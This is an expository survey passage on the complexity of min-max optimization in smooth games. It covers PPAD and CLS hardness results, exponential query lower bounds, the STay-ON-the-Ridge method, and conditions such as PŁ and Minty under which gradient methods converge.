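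The proof uses a polynomial construction, but the resulting games are huge even for small circuits. With 10 nodes, m = 10 and ρ = 0.1, each player would have about 2 × 10⁴⁵ coordinates and ε would be about 7 × 10⁻⁹³. Bernasconi and Castiglioni present their theorem as a more fundamental reason why generative adversarial networks are hard to train. The theorem does rule out a method that works efficiently on all smooth games, but a game built to simulate a circuit may have little in common with one between two image networks.

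### Hardness for quadratic payoffs

The problem is PPAD-hard even for quadratic polynomials with inverse-polynomial ε, so the hardness does not depend on complicated payoffs with many smooth thresholds. Two papers proved this independently in June 2026: *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials*, by Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, and *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games*, by Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues.

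Bernasconi and colleagues first replace the thresholds with extra variables that the minimizer controls. For a NOR gate with inputs u and v, the payoff includes the terms

a(3m − Rᵤ) + a′(3m − Rᵥ) + βb(a + a′ − ½) + β²bH,

where a, a′ and b lie between 0 and 1, β is a very small number, and H is the sum of F(xᵢ) · (xᵢ − yᵢ) at the output node. The minimizer sets a close to 1 if Rᵤ is clearly above 3m and close to 0 if it is clearly below, and does the same for a′ and Rᵥ. The later terms are too small to change this. The minimizer then sets b close to 1 if both a and a′ are close to 0, and close to 0 if either is close to 1, so b is the signal of the NOR gate.

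No term has a degree above 3. The unwanted influence Δ is now −a, so the guesses only need to cover the numbers from 0 to 1. But the term β²bH could now affect the minimizer's choice of b, so Bernasconi and colleagues had to prove that H stays below a bound that does not depend on the number of copies.

Reducing the degree from 3 to 2 can't preserve exact solutions, because a quadratic game always has a stationary point with rational coordinates, while some cubic games have none. The 2025 paper by Anagnostides and colleagues gives an example with two teammates and one adversary, each with two actions. In its only equilibrium, one teammate plays the first action with probability (3 − √3)/6.

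Approximate solutions are enough, however, and for these only the gradients matter. Any product of three variables is a weighted sum of cubes of averages of those variables, so it suffices to imitate θ³, whose derivative is 3θ². For this, Bernasconi and colleagues use the quadratic expression

Σᵢ (6i/k²)(θ − i/k)zᵢ, with i running from 1 to k,

where the maximizer chooses each zᵢ between 0 and 1. The maximizer sets zᵢ to 1 if θ is above i/k and to 0 if it is below. With k = 10 and θ = 0.55, the first five variables are 1, and the derivative with respect to θ is 0.06 × (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5) = 0.9. The correct value is 3 × 0.55² = 0.9075, and a larger k brings the two closer. Anagnostides and colleagues use a related method in which extra variables select a tangent to the cubic curve.

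The problem remains hard even if no variable is squared and each variable appears in at most three terms of the polynomial. The nonconvexity then comes entirely from products of two variables belonging to the same player. This hardness result cannot be extended much further, since the problem is easy when the payoff is bilinear, meaning that every product combines one variable from each player. The simplicity of the hard payoffs weakens the objection that hard games are exotic, although the coefficients still have to encode a circuit.

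### Two teams of two

When no variable is squared, the payoff is linear in each variable. We can therefore assign each variable to a separate player, who chooses between 0 and 1 and plays 1 with probability equal to the variable's value. The players with the minimizer's variables form one team, and those with the maximizer's form the other. The game is polymatrix because each product involves only two players, and its approximate Nash equilibria correspond to approximate stationary points.

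Yang Cai and Daskalakis showed in 2011 that such games are PPAD-hard with three groups of players, where players in the same group have a common interest and players in different groups are opponents. The two-group case remained open until the June 2026 papers.

Both papers also reduce the number of players to two per team. In Bernasconi and colleagues' version, each of the four players controls many variables that are never multiplied together, and acts by naming one of them and a value for it. A player might prefer to name only the variables that give the highest payoff, so an added hide-and-seek game penalizes players for naming some variables more often than others.

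The problem is easy at moderate accuracy in a two-against-one game, but adding a second adversary makes it PPAD-complete. Anagnostides and colleagues suggest that this hardness explains why several natural learning methods had failed to converge in two-against-two games.

### One variable per player

All the PPAD-hardness results for independent players need many variables or many actions. With a few variables, a grid search takes time polynomial in 1/ε, so the problem can be hard only if ε is exponentially small.

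Fearnley and colleagues' CLS-completeness theorem for gradient descent concerns this case and holds even for functions on a square. Their construction encodes a PPAD-hard problem but also creates unwanted stationary points, so they embed a PLS-hard problem that must be solved to find any of those points. Finding any stationary point therefore solves one of the two problems. Any problem in CLS can be reduced to either one, so this proves CLS-hardness.

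If the minimizer has two variables and the payoff does not depend on the maximizer's choice, a min-max problem is just minimization over a square. The theorem therefore covers every min-max setting in which at least one player has two or more variables. Kalavasis, Patsilinakos and colleagues settled the remaining case in *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (October 2026) by proving CLS-hardness when each player has a single variable in [0, 1].

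They start from End-of-Potential-Line, a version of End-of-the-Line in which every node also has a number, its potential, that increases along each line. Other researchers had shown that this problem is CLS-complete. The construction draws the lines on a large square grid:

1. Each node gets a position on the diagonal of the grid, and nodes with a higher potential are farther up and to the right.
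2. An arrow from one node to the next becomes a path that goes right and then up. Where two paths cross, a small local change reroutes them.
3. Away from the paths, the payoff is x − y plus a constant. The minimizer lowers x and the maximizer lowers y, so both move toward the bottom-left corner.
4. The corner would be a stationary point, so the path for the known starting node begins there and leads away from it.
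5. Along the paths, the payoff takes values above and below the background, arranged so that neither gradient vanishes until a path ends.

Gradient descent-ascent then has approximate fixed points only at the ends of the lines, excluding the known start. Inside the square, descent and descent-ascent have the same fixed points because both require a zero gradient. On the boundary, their fixed points differ because one player moves uphill in descent-ascent, so Kalavasis and colleagues had to design new paths and analyze the boundary separately.

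The required accuracy ε is 0.01/N², where N is the side of the grid before it is scaled down to the unit square. If the nodes have 100-bit names and 100-bit potentials, N is about 3 × 10⁶¹ and ε is about 10⁻¹²⁵. Writing ε down takes only about 415 bits, so a running time polynomial in 1/ε does not count as efficient here. The problem also lies in PPAD, so its exact difficulty is between CLS and PPAD.

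### How much accuracy makes each problem hard

The table compares the results, where "moderate" means that 1/ε is polynomial in the number of variables or actions.

| Problem | Feasible set | ε | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coupled players, smooth payoff | Polytope inside a cube of growing dimension | Moderate | PPAD-complete |
| Coupled players, payoff quadratic in x and linear in y | x and y in [0,1]ᵈ and close together | Constant | PPAD-complete |
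| Independent players, quadratic payoff | [0,1]ᵈ for each player | Moderate | PPAD-complete |
| Two-against-two team game | A mixed strategy for each player, with a growing number of actions | Moderate | PPAD-complete |
| Two-against-one team game | Same | Exponentially small | CLS-complete |
| Independent players, one variable each | [0,1]² | Exponentially small | CLS-hard |
| Minimizing one smooth function | [0,1]² | Exponentially small | CLS-complete |
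| Minimizing one smooth function | [0,1]ᵈ | Moderate | Polynomial time |

The last row shows the contrast with ordinary optimization. For a function with values between −B and B and smoothness constant L, Daskalakis and colleagues note that projected gradient descent finds an approximate local minimum in on the order of BL/ε steps. With B = L = 1 and ε = 0.001, that is roughly 1,000 steps, regardless of the number of variables. With two opposed players and many variables, the problem is hard even at accuracies where gradient descent on a single function would succeed.

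These hardness results apply even to algorithms that can read the program that computes the payoff. For algorithms that can only look up payoffs and gradients at chosen points, Bernasconi and colleagues proved an exponential lower bound that needs no complexity assumption.

No one yet knows whether two-team games are hard when ε is a constant such as 0.01. With a fixed number of players, a computer could try every short list of actions of the kind Lipton and Young described. For n actions and a fixed ε, this takes roughly n to the power log n steps, which is more than polynomial but much less than exponential. Aviad Rubinstein showed in 2016 that, under a plausible complexity assumption, no algorithm can be much faster for general-sum games. Anagnostides and colleagues list the same question for team games as an important open problem.

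## How many queries a local equilibrium takes

The PPAD-hardness results rule out polynomial-time algorithms only if PPAD does not equal P. Researchers can avoid this assumption by counting how many times an algorithm queries the payoff and its gradients, instead of measuring its running time.

### The query model

In the query model, an algorithm can rely on f being smooth but has no access to its formula. It chooses a pair of points (x, y), receives f(x, y) and both players' gradients there, and uses all the answers so far to choose the next pair. Arkadi Nemirovsky and David Yudin set out this way of studying optimization in 1983. The model does not limit computation between queries, so a lower bound on queries would hold even if P equaled NP.

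The model is close to how people train neural networks, since the usual training methods only use gradients at the current parameters. But a query lower bound does not apply to an algorithm that reads the program for f, and a problem that takes few queries can still require a lot of computation. For example, finding a stationary point of a quadratic payoff is PPAD-hard. The gradient of a quadratic function is linear, so if each player has 100 variables, the gradients at 201 suitable points determine every coefficient that matters. The algorithm can then search for a stationary point without further queries, although the search may take exponentially long.

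Xi Chen, Yuhao Li and Mihalis Yannakakis found a similar gap in 2024 for maps that bring every pair of points closer together. Their method locates the fixed point of such a map with polynomially many queries but does not run in polynomial time.

### Why minimization takes few queries

Suppose a single player wants to minimize a function f with smoothness constant L. The player takes a gradient step of size 1/L and, if this leaves the feasible set, moves to the nearest feasible point. Let s be the resulting move from x. Then

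f(x + s) ≤ f(x) + ∇f(x) · s + (L/2)|s|²

∇f(x) · s ≤ −L|s|².

The first inequality follows from smoothness. The second holds because x + s is the feasible point nearest to x − ∇f(x)/L. Combining them gives

f(x + s) ≤ f(x) − (L/2)|s|².

Each move longer than ε/L lowers f by more than ε²/(2L). If f can fall by at most Δ in total, then within about 2LΔ/ε² steps the player reaches a point where the move has length at most ε/L. The gradient at that point has length at most ε, unless the point is at the edge of the feasible set. With L = Δ = 1 and ε = 0.01, this takes at most about 20,000 steps, regardless of how many variables f has.

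The previous section gave a bound of order 1/ε for minimization, but there ε measured how much a short move could still lower f. The two bounds agree because, where the gradient has length g, a short move can lower f by about g²/L. Even the best algorithm needs a number of queries at least polynomial in 1/ε.

The proof works because f falls at every step. In gradient descent-ascent, the minimizer's part of the step lowers f and the maximizer's part raises it, so the value may go either way. The value may also return to where it started. Let f = xy on [−1, 1], and let the players take turns making their best reply, starting at (1, 1):

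- The minimizer moves to (−1, 1), and the payoff falls from 1 to −1.
- The maximizer moves to (−1, −1), and the payoff rises to 1.
- The minimizer moves to (1, −1), and the payoff falls to −1.
- The maximizer moves back to (1, 1), and the payoff rises to 1.

If both players wanted to lower f, they could never come back to the same point.

Daskalakis and colleagues explain that this also affects how much a searcher can learn from a query. If each such move changes f by 1 and both players are minimizing, the value falls by 1,000 over 1,000 moves, so a searcher can tell from one query how far along the path a point is. The path also has to be short if f has a small range. With opposed players, the value can keep going up and down within a small range however long the path is, so a query in the middle gives almost no clue to where the path ends.

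### The lower bound for coupled constraints

Daskalakis and colleagues' PPAD-hardness proof for coupled constraints also gave the first exponential lower bound on the number of queries needed to find a local min-max equilibrium. It relies on a 1989 theorem by Michael Hirsch, Papadimitriou and Stephen Vavasis, which shows that finding an approximate fixed point of a continuous map from a d-dimensional cube to itself can take exponentially many queries in d. This holds even if the map at most doubles the distance between any two points and the required accuracy is constant.

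The proof turns the map into a coloring of a grid and the coloring into a payoff. Looking up the colors at one corner takes one query to the map. The payoff at any point combines the colors of only d + 1 corners, so an algorithm that solves the game with Q queries could find the fixed point with (d + 1)Q queries to the map. Daskalakis and colleagues conclude that the game requires at least 2ᵈ/(d + 1) queries, which is more than 10²⁸ for d = 100. The bound holds even when 1/ε and the Lipschitz and smoothness constants are polynomial in d.

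As Bernasconi and colleagues point out, this bound depends on the coupling, because the payoff is linear in the maximizer's variables.

### The lower bound for independent players

*Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* (Bernasconi et al., May 2026) proves an exponential lower bound without coupled constraints, so each player chooses freely from the cube [0,1]ᵈ. The payoff lies between −1 and 1, and both the payoff and its gradient have Lipschitz constant 1. For an ε that shrinks only polynomially as d grows, every algorithm that finds an ε-first-order stationary point needs at least 2^(dᶜ) queries in the worst case, for some constant c > 0.

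The bound still applies if each query returns all derivatives up to any fixed order, including second derivatives.

#### Hiding part of the circuit

The earlier PPAD-hardness proof for independent players combined a Pure-Circuit problem with a linear variational inequality. Neither is hard in the query model, because an algorithm that knows the circuit can solve it without queries, and a linear map in m variables can be determined with only m + 1 queries. Bernasconi and colleagues therefore had to replace both problems.

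The first step is to add a third type of gate to the circuit, an oracle gate, which applies a hidden function to its input bits. Its output must be correct only when every input is 0 or 1. The hidden function encodes the coloring of a grid in k dimensions. The input bits specify a grid point and a coordinate, and the output shows whether the original map moves that point up or down in that coordinate. A solution to the circuit reveals where the coloring has an approximate fixed point.

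Each side of the grid has a constant number of points, so the circuit needs only on the order of k³ nodes. Finding the fixed point takes a number of lookups exponential in k, so a circuit with m nodes can require a number exponential in m^(1/3).

The payoff has to be smooth, so the hidden function also needs values between the corners of its cube. Bernasconi and colleagues let each corner affect only the points near it. An ordinary average over all the corners would not work for the proof, because a gate with N inputs has 2ᴺ corners and a single query to f could then require exponentially many lookups. In their construction, if every input is within 1/6 of the corresponding bit of a corner, the gate returns the hidden value at that corner. If any input is between 1/3 and 2/3, it returns ½. Between these regions, the output changes smoothly. For example, the inputs (0.1, 0.95) need one lookup,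 at (0, 1), while (0.5, 0.95) needs none.

#### Two ways to solve the same circuit

To replace the variational inequality, the proof turns the circuit into a smooth map F from [0,1]ᵐ to itself, with one coordinate for each node. At a NOR gate, for example, the output coordinate of F is 1 if the two input coordinates add up to at most 1/3, and 0 if they add up to at least 2/3. If F moves every coordinate of a point z by at most 1/12, we can get a solution to the circuit from z by reading coordinates of at most 1/6 as 0, those of at least 5/6 as 1, and the rest as undetermined.

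Each node again has n copies of points xᵢ and yᵢ, and the total gap between them stores the node's bit. If s is the signal from the gate that controls the node, the node contributes

s · Σᵢ (F(zᵢ) − zᵢ) · (yᵢ − xᵢ) + Σᵢ Mᵢ|xᵢ − yᵢ|²

to the payoff, where zᵢ is the midpoint of xᵢ and yᵢ. The numbers Mᵢ are guesses that cancel the influence of later gates, as in the earlier proof. When s = 0, the gaps close and the node reads as 0. When s = 1, there are many copies with a good guess, and the proof must show that they either have large gaps or reveal a fixed point.

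Suppose one of these copies has a very small gap. Apart from small errors, both players' gradients point toward F(zᵢ). Let x, y, z and F stand for one coordinate of xᵢ, yᵢ, zᵢ and F(zᵢ). Since neither player can gain much by moving to F, the stationarity conditions give

(F − z)(F − x) ≤ 1/144 and (F − z)(F − y) ≤ 1/144.

The average of the two left sides is (F − z)², because z is halfway between x and y. So F and z differ by at most 1/12 in every coordinate, and zᵢ solves the circuit. If no copy solves the circuit in this way, the gaps are large wherever they should be, and the stored bits solve it.

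Polynomially many lookups of the hidden function are enough to answer each query about f or its gradients. If polynomially many queries could find a stationary point, polynomially many lookups could therefore solve the circuit, which is impossible. The game has on the order of m¹² variables per player, so the exponent c in the theorem is about 1/36. The bound is exponential in this weak sense, and Bernasconi and colleagues leave open how much the part of the bound that comes from the circuit's size can be improved.

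### When polynomially many queries are enough

The lower bound applies only when there are many variables and the required accuracy is high. If each player has one variable and f and its gradient have Lipschitz constant 1, a 121-by-121 grid contains a stationary point for ε = 0.01, so about 15,000 queries are enough. With 100 variables per player, a grid with the same spacing would have more than 10⁴¹⁶ points.

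No one knows whether the problem stays hard with many variables when ε is a constant such as 0.1. Bernasconi and colleagues note that an algorithm might exist that uses d to a power of order 1/ε queries. This is polynomial in d for any fixed ε, but may still be impractical. If the power were exactly 1/ε, a game with 1,000 variables and ε = 0.1 would take 10³⁰ queries.

Polynomially many queries are also enough if the payoff is concave in the maximizer's variables, even if it is nonconvex in the minimizer's. The number depends on what counts as a solution. *Optimal Deterministic First-Order Oracle Complexity for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Optimization* (2026) lists methods that need about 1/ε^2.5 queries to find a point that is nearly stationary for both players. Other methods need about 1/ε³ queries to find a nearly stationary point of the function the minimizer faces when the maximizer always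 gives the best reply.

Wu, Gu and Yang (2026) proved in *Lower Bounds for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Optimization* that the second rate is the best possible, up to a logarithmic factor, for a large class of deterministic methods. These methods start at zero and change a variable only after some gradient has had a nonzero entry for it.

The table gives the number of queries for each kind of payoff, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors.

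| Payoff | Goal | Queries | With ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convex-concave | Approximate global equilibrium | Polynomial in d and log(1/ε) | Depends on d |
| One nonconvex function | Stationary point | 1/ε² | 10,000 |
| Nonconvex-concave | Stationary point for both players | 1/ε^2.5 | 100,000 |
| Nonconvex-concave | Stationary point for the minimizer, given best replies | 1/ε³ | 1 million |
| Nonconvex-nonconcave | Stationary point for both players | At least 2^(dᶜ) when 1/ε is a large enough polynomial in d | Unknown for large d |

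### A method that always arrives

A method can be guaranteed to reach a local equilibrium and still be slow. In *STay-ON-the-Ridge*, Daskalakis, Golowich and colleagues (2022) gave the first such method for smooth nonconvex-nonconcave games. It satisfies the conditions for a stationary point one variable at a time, rather than having both players follow their gradients.

Suppose every variable lies between 0 and 1. A variable is satisfied if its player cannot gain from a small change in it, either because the gradient in that variable is zero or because the variable is already at 0 or 1 and the player would like to push it further. A point is stationary when all variables are satisfied.

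The method starts with every variable at 0 and works through them in a fixed order. While working on one variable, it keeps all the earlier ones satisfied. Those at a boundary stay there, and the others move so that their gradients remain zero. Later variables stay at 0. If a variable reaches a boundary, the method either fixes it there or goes back to an earlier variable. If a variable at a boundary is about to become unsatisfied, the method lets it move again.

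Let f = (x − ½)(y − ½), where the minimizer picks x and the maximizer picks y. This is the game xy, in which gradient descent-ascent spirals outward, with the solution moved to (½, ½). From (0, 0), the path has three parts:

1. The minimizer would like to increase x, since y is below ½. The path goes right to (1, 0), where x reaches its upper bound and is satisfied.
2. The maximizer would like to increase y, since x is above ½. The path goes up to (1, ½). If y rose any further, the minimizer would want to lower x, so x would no longer be satisfied.
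3. The method now lets x move but keeps the minimizer's gradient at zero, which means that y has to stay at ½. The path goes left until the maximizer's gradient is also zero, at (½, ½).

The payoff starts at ¼, falls to −¼, rises to 0 and stays there for the last part of the path. No single quantity improves throughout. In the third part, x moves only because this brings the maximizer's gradient to zero, even though the minimizer gains nothing.

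#### Why the path ends

The proof that the method stops uses the same reasoning as End-of-the-Line. The method can begin a new part of its path at only finitely many points. Each of these points has at most one successor, because the rules determine where the path goes next, and at most one predecessor, because one can follow the path backward in only one way. The starting point has no predecessor, so the path from it must stop, and it can stop only where every variable is satisfied.

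The proof makes three technical assumptions. When some gradients are zero, the matrix of their derivatives must be safely invertible, so that the path's direction is well defined. The path also must not hit two walls at once or run along a wall it has just touched. Daskalakis and colleagues argue that a tiny random change to the game should make all three assumptions hold while barely affecting its solutions, but they leave a full proof open.

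#### Why the path can be long

The 2022 paper bounds the number of possible starting points for new parts of the path by dividing the volume of a cube by the volume of a small ball around each one. With n variables in total, this gives at most

n · 4ⁿ / Vₙ(r), where r = 2a²/(√n · Lb²).

Here Vₙ(r) is the volume of an n-dimensional ball of radius r, a and b bound how much the matrices in the first assumption shrink or stretch vectors, and L limits how fast these matrices change. If a, b and L are all 1, the bound is about 400 million for 10 variables and 10¹⁷² for 100. The bound on the length of each part is also exponential in n.

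These are only upper bounds, and the path may be much shorter in a particular game. But the query lower bound covers methods that use second derivatives, as this one does, so no refinement of it can guarantee a polynomial number of queries on every smooth game. A computer also has to follow the curved path in discrete steps, which adds computation. Daskalakis and colleagues prove that this works if the steps are small enough, but they don't give a polynomial bound on the number of steps.

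The experiments compared STay-ON-the-Ridge with gradient descent-ascent, extra-gradient and Follow-the-Ridge, which has a guarantee only when it starts close to a solution. In one game, gradient descent-ascent and extra-gradient ended up in the same cycle from every starting point except the solution itself. In another, all three older methods reached the solution only when they started nearby. STay-ON-the-Ridge reached the solution from the corner (−1, −1) in both games, but each game had only two variables.

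The method may also reach a poor solution. In the (x − y)² game on [0, 1], it stops immediately at (0, 0), where the maximizer gets the lowest possible payoff.

### Are the hard games realistic?

One objection is that the hard games look nothing like the games people want to solve. The games in the query lower bound are certainly strange, because the constants in the proof turn a circuit of only 10 nodes into a game with about 10⁷⁶ variables per player, far more than any neural network has.

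Daskalakis and colleagues respond to this kind of concern in their 2020 paper by arguing that the theoretical gap between min-max problems and minimization matches what happens in practice. Researchers who use gradient methods on min-max problems often find that training oscillates, diverges, or passes through poor solutions. Finding a global minimum is also hard in the worst case, but in minimization simple gradient methods usually find good local solutions, and they have driven much of the progress in deep learning.

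Unstable training is only weak evidence that practical games require many queries. Gradient descent-ascent also cycles in games with two variables, where a grid search quickly finds a stationary point. The instability may be a fault of the method, and a better one could work well on the games that arise in practice even though none works on all smooth games. Bernasconi and colleagues note that most applications have payoffs that are neither convex in x nor concave in y. Their theorem rules out an efficient general-purpose replacement for gradient descent in such games at high accuracy. But people who train neural networks may be satisfied with much lower accuracy, for which no exponential lower bound is known.

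## Nonconvex objectives with enough structure to solve

The hardness results concern worst-case smooth payoffs, but the payoffs in many applications have extra structure. With some kinds of structure, simple algorithms find a stationary point, or even a global equilibrium, in polynomial time. They succeed because the structure provides a quantity that improves at every step, which gradient descent-ascent lacks in general.

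### Payoffs that are concave for the maximizer

In some games, the payoff f(x, y) is concave in the maximizer's variable y but may be nonconvex in the minimizer's variable x. *A Single-Loop Method with Optimal Leading-Order Oracle Complexity* (Zhang, Xu and So, 2026) mentions group-robust learning as an example. The minimizer picks the parameters x of a model, which has a different loss on each of several groups of people. The maximizer picks a weight for each group, and the payoff is the weighted average of the losses. The payoff is linear in the weights, and therefore concave in them, however irregular the losses are.

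Let Φ(x) be the payoff when the maximizer plays its best reply to x. In the example, this is the loss of the worst-off group. Computing Φ(x) is easy because it only requires maximizing a concave function, so the game reduces to minimizing Φ.

Φ can have kinks even when f is smooth. If two groups have losses 1 + x and 1 − x, then Φ(x) = 1 + |x|. Its gradient has length 1 everywhere except at the minimum, so a small gradient is not a useful stopping rule. Algorithms can instead move from the current point x to the point x′ that minimizes

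Φ(x′) + L|x′ − x|²,

where L is the smoothness constant of f. Since f curves downward in x at a rate of at most L and the added term curves upward at a rate of 2L, each move only requires solving a convex-concave game.

Staying at x was also an option, so Φ(x′) + L|x′ − x|² ≤ Φ(x). Each move longer than ε/(2L) therefore lowers Φ by more than ε²/(4L). If Φ can fall by at most Δ, a move of length ε/(2L) or less must occur within about 4LΔ/ε² moves. The point x′ where that move ends is nearly stationary, because no direction from there lowers Φ at a rate above ε. In the two-group example L is 2, and any start within ¼ of the minimum reaches it in one move.

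The number of queries each move takes explains why the two goals in the previous section have different rates. To make the payoff strongly concave in y, and so solve the convex-concave game quickly, the algorithm subtracts a small penalty (r/2)|y|² from it. Solving the game then takes about √(L/r) queries, up to logarithmic factors. Let D be the diameter of the maximizer's feasible set.

- If both players' gradients must be nearly stationary, the penalty may change the maximizer's gradient by about ε. This allows r = ε/D, and the total is of order 1/ε^2.5.
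- If Φ itself must be nearly stationary, the penalty may change Φ by only about ε²/L, or it would hide the progress of a move. This requires r to be about ε²/(LD²), and the total is of order 1/ε³.

*Optimal Deterministic First-Order Oracle Complexity for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Optimization* proves that no deterministic method using payoffs and gradients can improve on either rate. Wu and colleagues' lower bound covered only the second goal and a narrower class of methods.

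Simpler algorithms used to have much worse guarantees. For the second goal, gradient descent-ascent with a larger step for the maximizer has a query bound of order 1/ε⁶, and a smoothed version has a bound of order 1/ε⁴. With ε = 0.01 and constants left out, these are 10¹² and 10⁸ queries, compared with 10⁶ for the best methods. Zhang and colleagues match the best rates, apart from a smaller start-up term, without solving a separate game for each move. Their algorithm updates both players and the reference point x together, using at most three gradient evaluations per step.

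The game with payoff (x − y)² violates the condition because the payoff is convex in y. With one variable, the maximizer can compare the two ends of the interval, but with 100 variables there are 2¹⁰⁰ corners to compare, and maximizing a convex quadratic function over a cube is NP-hard in general.

It is usually easy to check from the formula whether the payoff is concave in the maximizer's choice. For example, group weights enter the payoff linearly, so it is concave in them whatever network the minimizer trains. Concavity generally fails when the maximizer's choice also passes through a network, as with the discriminator in a generative adversarial network or the noise that an attacker adds to an image. The theorems also require smooth losses, and even when both conditions hold, they guarantee only a stationary point for the model.

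### Why the players' constraints must be independent

The reduction to Φ relies on product constraints. Suppose each player chooses from the cube [−1, 1]ᵈ and the payoff is

x · Qx + C|x|² − C|y|²,

where Q is any symmetric matrix and C is large. This payoff is strongly convex in x and strongly concave in y, so it is easy to solve if the players choose independently. But if a coupled constraint forces y to equal x, the last two terms cancel and Φ(x) = x · Qx. The minimizer then has to minimize an arbitrary quadratic function over a cube, which is NP-hard. *Minimax Problems with Coupled Linear Constraints* (2021) proves that coupled linear constraints can make such problems NP-hard even when the payoff is strongly convex-concave.

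Coupling also changes the effect of moving first. With d = 1 and a payoff of ½x² − y², a minimizer who moves first can play x = 1. The maximizer must then play y = 1, and the payoff is −½. If the maximizer moves first, it plays 0 and the payoff is 0. Each player therefore does better by moving first, which is impossible in a zero-sum game with independent choices.

### Gradient dominance

A second condition allows the payoff to be nonconvex for both players. A function g satisfies the Polyak-Łojasiewicz (PŁ) condition with constant μ > 0 if

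|∇g(x)|² ≥ 2μ(g(x) − min g) for every x.

The gradient can then be small only where g is close to its minimum, so every stationary point is a global minimum. Gradient descent with step size 1/L lowers g by at least |∇g|²/(2L), which is at least μ/L times the gap between g and its minimum. The gap therefore shrinks by at least a constant factor at every step, as it does for strongly convex functions. If L/μ = 100, the gap falls to 1% of its initial size within 459 steps.

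*Global Convergence and Variance-Reduced Optimization for a Class of Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Problems* (Yang, Kiyavash and He, 2020) applies the condition to both players. The payoff must satisfy it in x for every fixed y, and the negative of the payoff must satisfy it in y for every fixed x. If both gradients vanish at some point, neither player can gain by any move, so every stationary point is a global equilibrium in pure strategies.

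Their example is the payoff

x² + 3 sin²x sin²y − 4y² − 10 sin²y,

which has an equilibrium at (0, 0). At x = y = π/2 it curves downward in x and upward in y, the wrong way for both players. But it satisfies the PŁ condition with constants of 1/16 for the minimizer and 1/11 for the maximizer.

Yang and colleagues proved that alternating gradient descent-ascent, in which the maximizer sees the minimizer's latest step before moving, converges to an equilibrium if one exists. Their measure of progress combines how far Φ(x) is above its minimum with how far y is from a best reply. It shrinks by a factor of at least

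1 − μ₁μ₂²/(36L³)

per step, where μ₁ and μ₂ are the two players' constants. The minimizer has to take much smaller steps than the maximizer, so that y stays close to a best reply. In their experiments, equal step sizes sometimes failed to reach an equilibrium even when they were small.

The guaranteed rate can be very slow. In the example, we can take L = 28, so each tenfold improvement could take about 3.5 billion steps under the bound. Yang and colleagues found that the method also converges at a steady rate in practice on this payoff.

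The game with payoff (x − y)² fails the condition for the maximizer, because the maximizer's gradient is zero at x = y, where its reply is worst. The game with payoff xy fails it for both players if their choices are unbounded, because neither player has a finite best reply when the other's choice is nonzero.

If only the maximizer's side satisfies the condition, algorithms can still find a stationary point of Φ. In *Solving Non-Convex Non-Concave Min-Max Games Under Polyak-Łojasiewicz Condition*, Sanjabi, Razaviyayn and Lee (2018) showed that taking several ascent steps for each descent step finds a first-order stationary point in about 1/ε² iterations. In *Lower Bounds for Nonconvex–PŁ Minimax Optimization*, Pan and Li (2026) determined how the number of queries depends on the condition number κ = L/μ. Deterministic methods need on the order of LΔκ/ε² queries. If the payoff is strongly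 concave in y, √κ can replace κ, up to logarithmic factors. With κ = 10,000, the weaker condition therefore requires about 100 times as many queries. In Pan and Li's hard examples, an algorithm has to discover about κ coordinates of y, one at a time, before it can reach each new coordinate of x.

The PŁ condition is harder to check than concavity. It must hold at every point, and it involves the value of a best reply, which is often what the algorithm is meant to find. Researchers have proved it for some problems, including a robust version of least squares and imitation learning in linear systems with quadratic costs. For neural networks, proofs usually rely on hidden convexity.

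### Gradients that point toward a solution

A third condition concerns the directions in which the players move. Write z for the pair (x, y), and let F(z) = (∇ₓf, −∇ᵧf), so that gradient descent-ascent moves in the direction −F(z). The Minty condition requires a feasible point z* such that

F(z) · (z − z*) ≥ 0 for every feasible z.

Geometrically, the Minty condition means that the players' joint movement never makes an angle of more than 90 degrees with the direction to z*. The condition restricts F at every point, whereas an ordinary variational inequality restricts F only at the solution.

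For example, let

f = xy + x²/(1 + x²) − y²/(1 + y²).

This payoff is not convex in x where |x| exceeds about 0.58, and not concave in y where |y| exceeds about 0.58. But with z* = (0, 0), the contributions of xy to F(z) · z cancel. The other two terms contribute 2x²/(1 + x²)² and 2y²/(1 + y²)², which are never negative.

A Minty point is always a global equilibrium. Setting y = y* in the condition gives ∇ₓf(x, y*) · (x − x*) ≥ 0, so the payoff never falls as the minimizer moves away from x* in a straight line. The same argument applies to the maximizer. Games without a pure equilibrium, such as the (x − y)² game on [−1, 1], therefore cannot satisfy the condition.

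#### Why extragradient converges

In the game xy, F(z) · z is zero, so the players always move at right angles to z and gradient descent-ascent spirals outward. The extragradient method first takes a trial step to w = z − aF(z), where the direction of movement has turned slightly inward. It then goes back to z and takes the real step in that direction, to z′ = z − aF(w).

The proof, for players without constraints, follows the distance to z*:

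|z′ − z*|² = |z − z*|² − 2aF(w) · (z − z*) + a²|F(w)|².

The Minty condition at w gives F(w) · (w − z*) ≥ 0, so F(w) · (z − z*) is at least F(w) · (z − w), which equals aF(w) · F(z). Substituting this and rearranging gives

|z′ − z*|² ≤ |z − z*|² − a²|F(z)|² + a²|F(w) − F(z)|².

Because f is smooth, F(w) and F(z) differ by at most aL|F(z)|. The squared distance therefore falls by at least a²(1 − a²L²)|F(z)|².

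Running the algorithm does not require knowing z*. With a = 1/(2L) and a starting point at distance R from z*, the algorithm finds a point with |F(z)| ≤ ε within about 16L²R²/(3ε²) steps. If L = R = 1 and ε = 0.01, that is about 53,000 steps, regardless of the number of variables.

However, the point it finds may not be z*. For example, on a slope with a flat ledge halfway down, the negative gradient always either points toward the bottom or is zero. The Minty condition therefore holds, but a method can stop on the ledge.

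#### Allowing some movement away

Diakonikolas, Daskalakis and Jordan (2020), in *Efficient Methods for Structured Nonconvex-Nonconcave Min-Max Optimization*, relax the requirement to

F(z) · (z − z*) ≥ −(ρ/2)|F(z)|²,

where z* is a stationary point and ρ is less than 1/(4L). Under this weak Minty condition the players may move away from z*, but only to a limited extent where the gradients are small. Diakonikolas and colleagues use a version of extragradient with a trial step of 1/L and a real step half as long. The shorter real step leaves a margin in the proof that covers the movement in the wrong direction.

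After k steps, the smallest |F|² at any trial point is at most

2LR²/(k(1/(4L) − ρ)).

With L = R = 1 and ε = 0.01, this takes 80,000 steps if ρ = 0 and 400,000 if ρ = 0.2.

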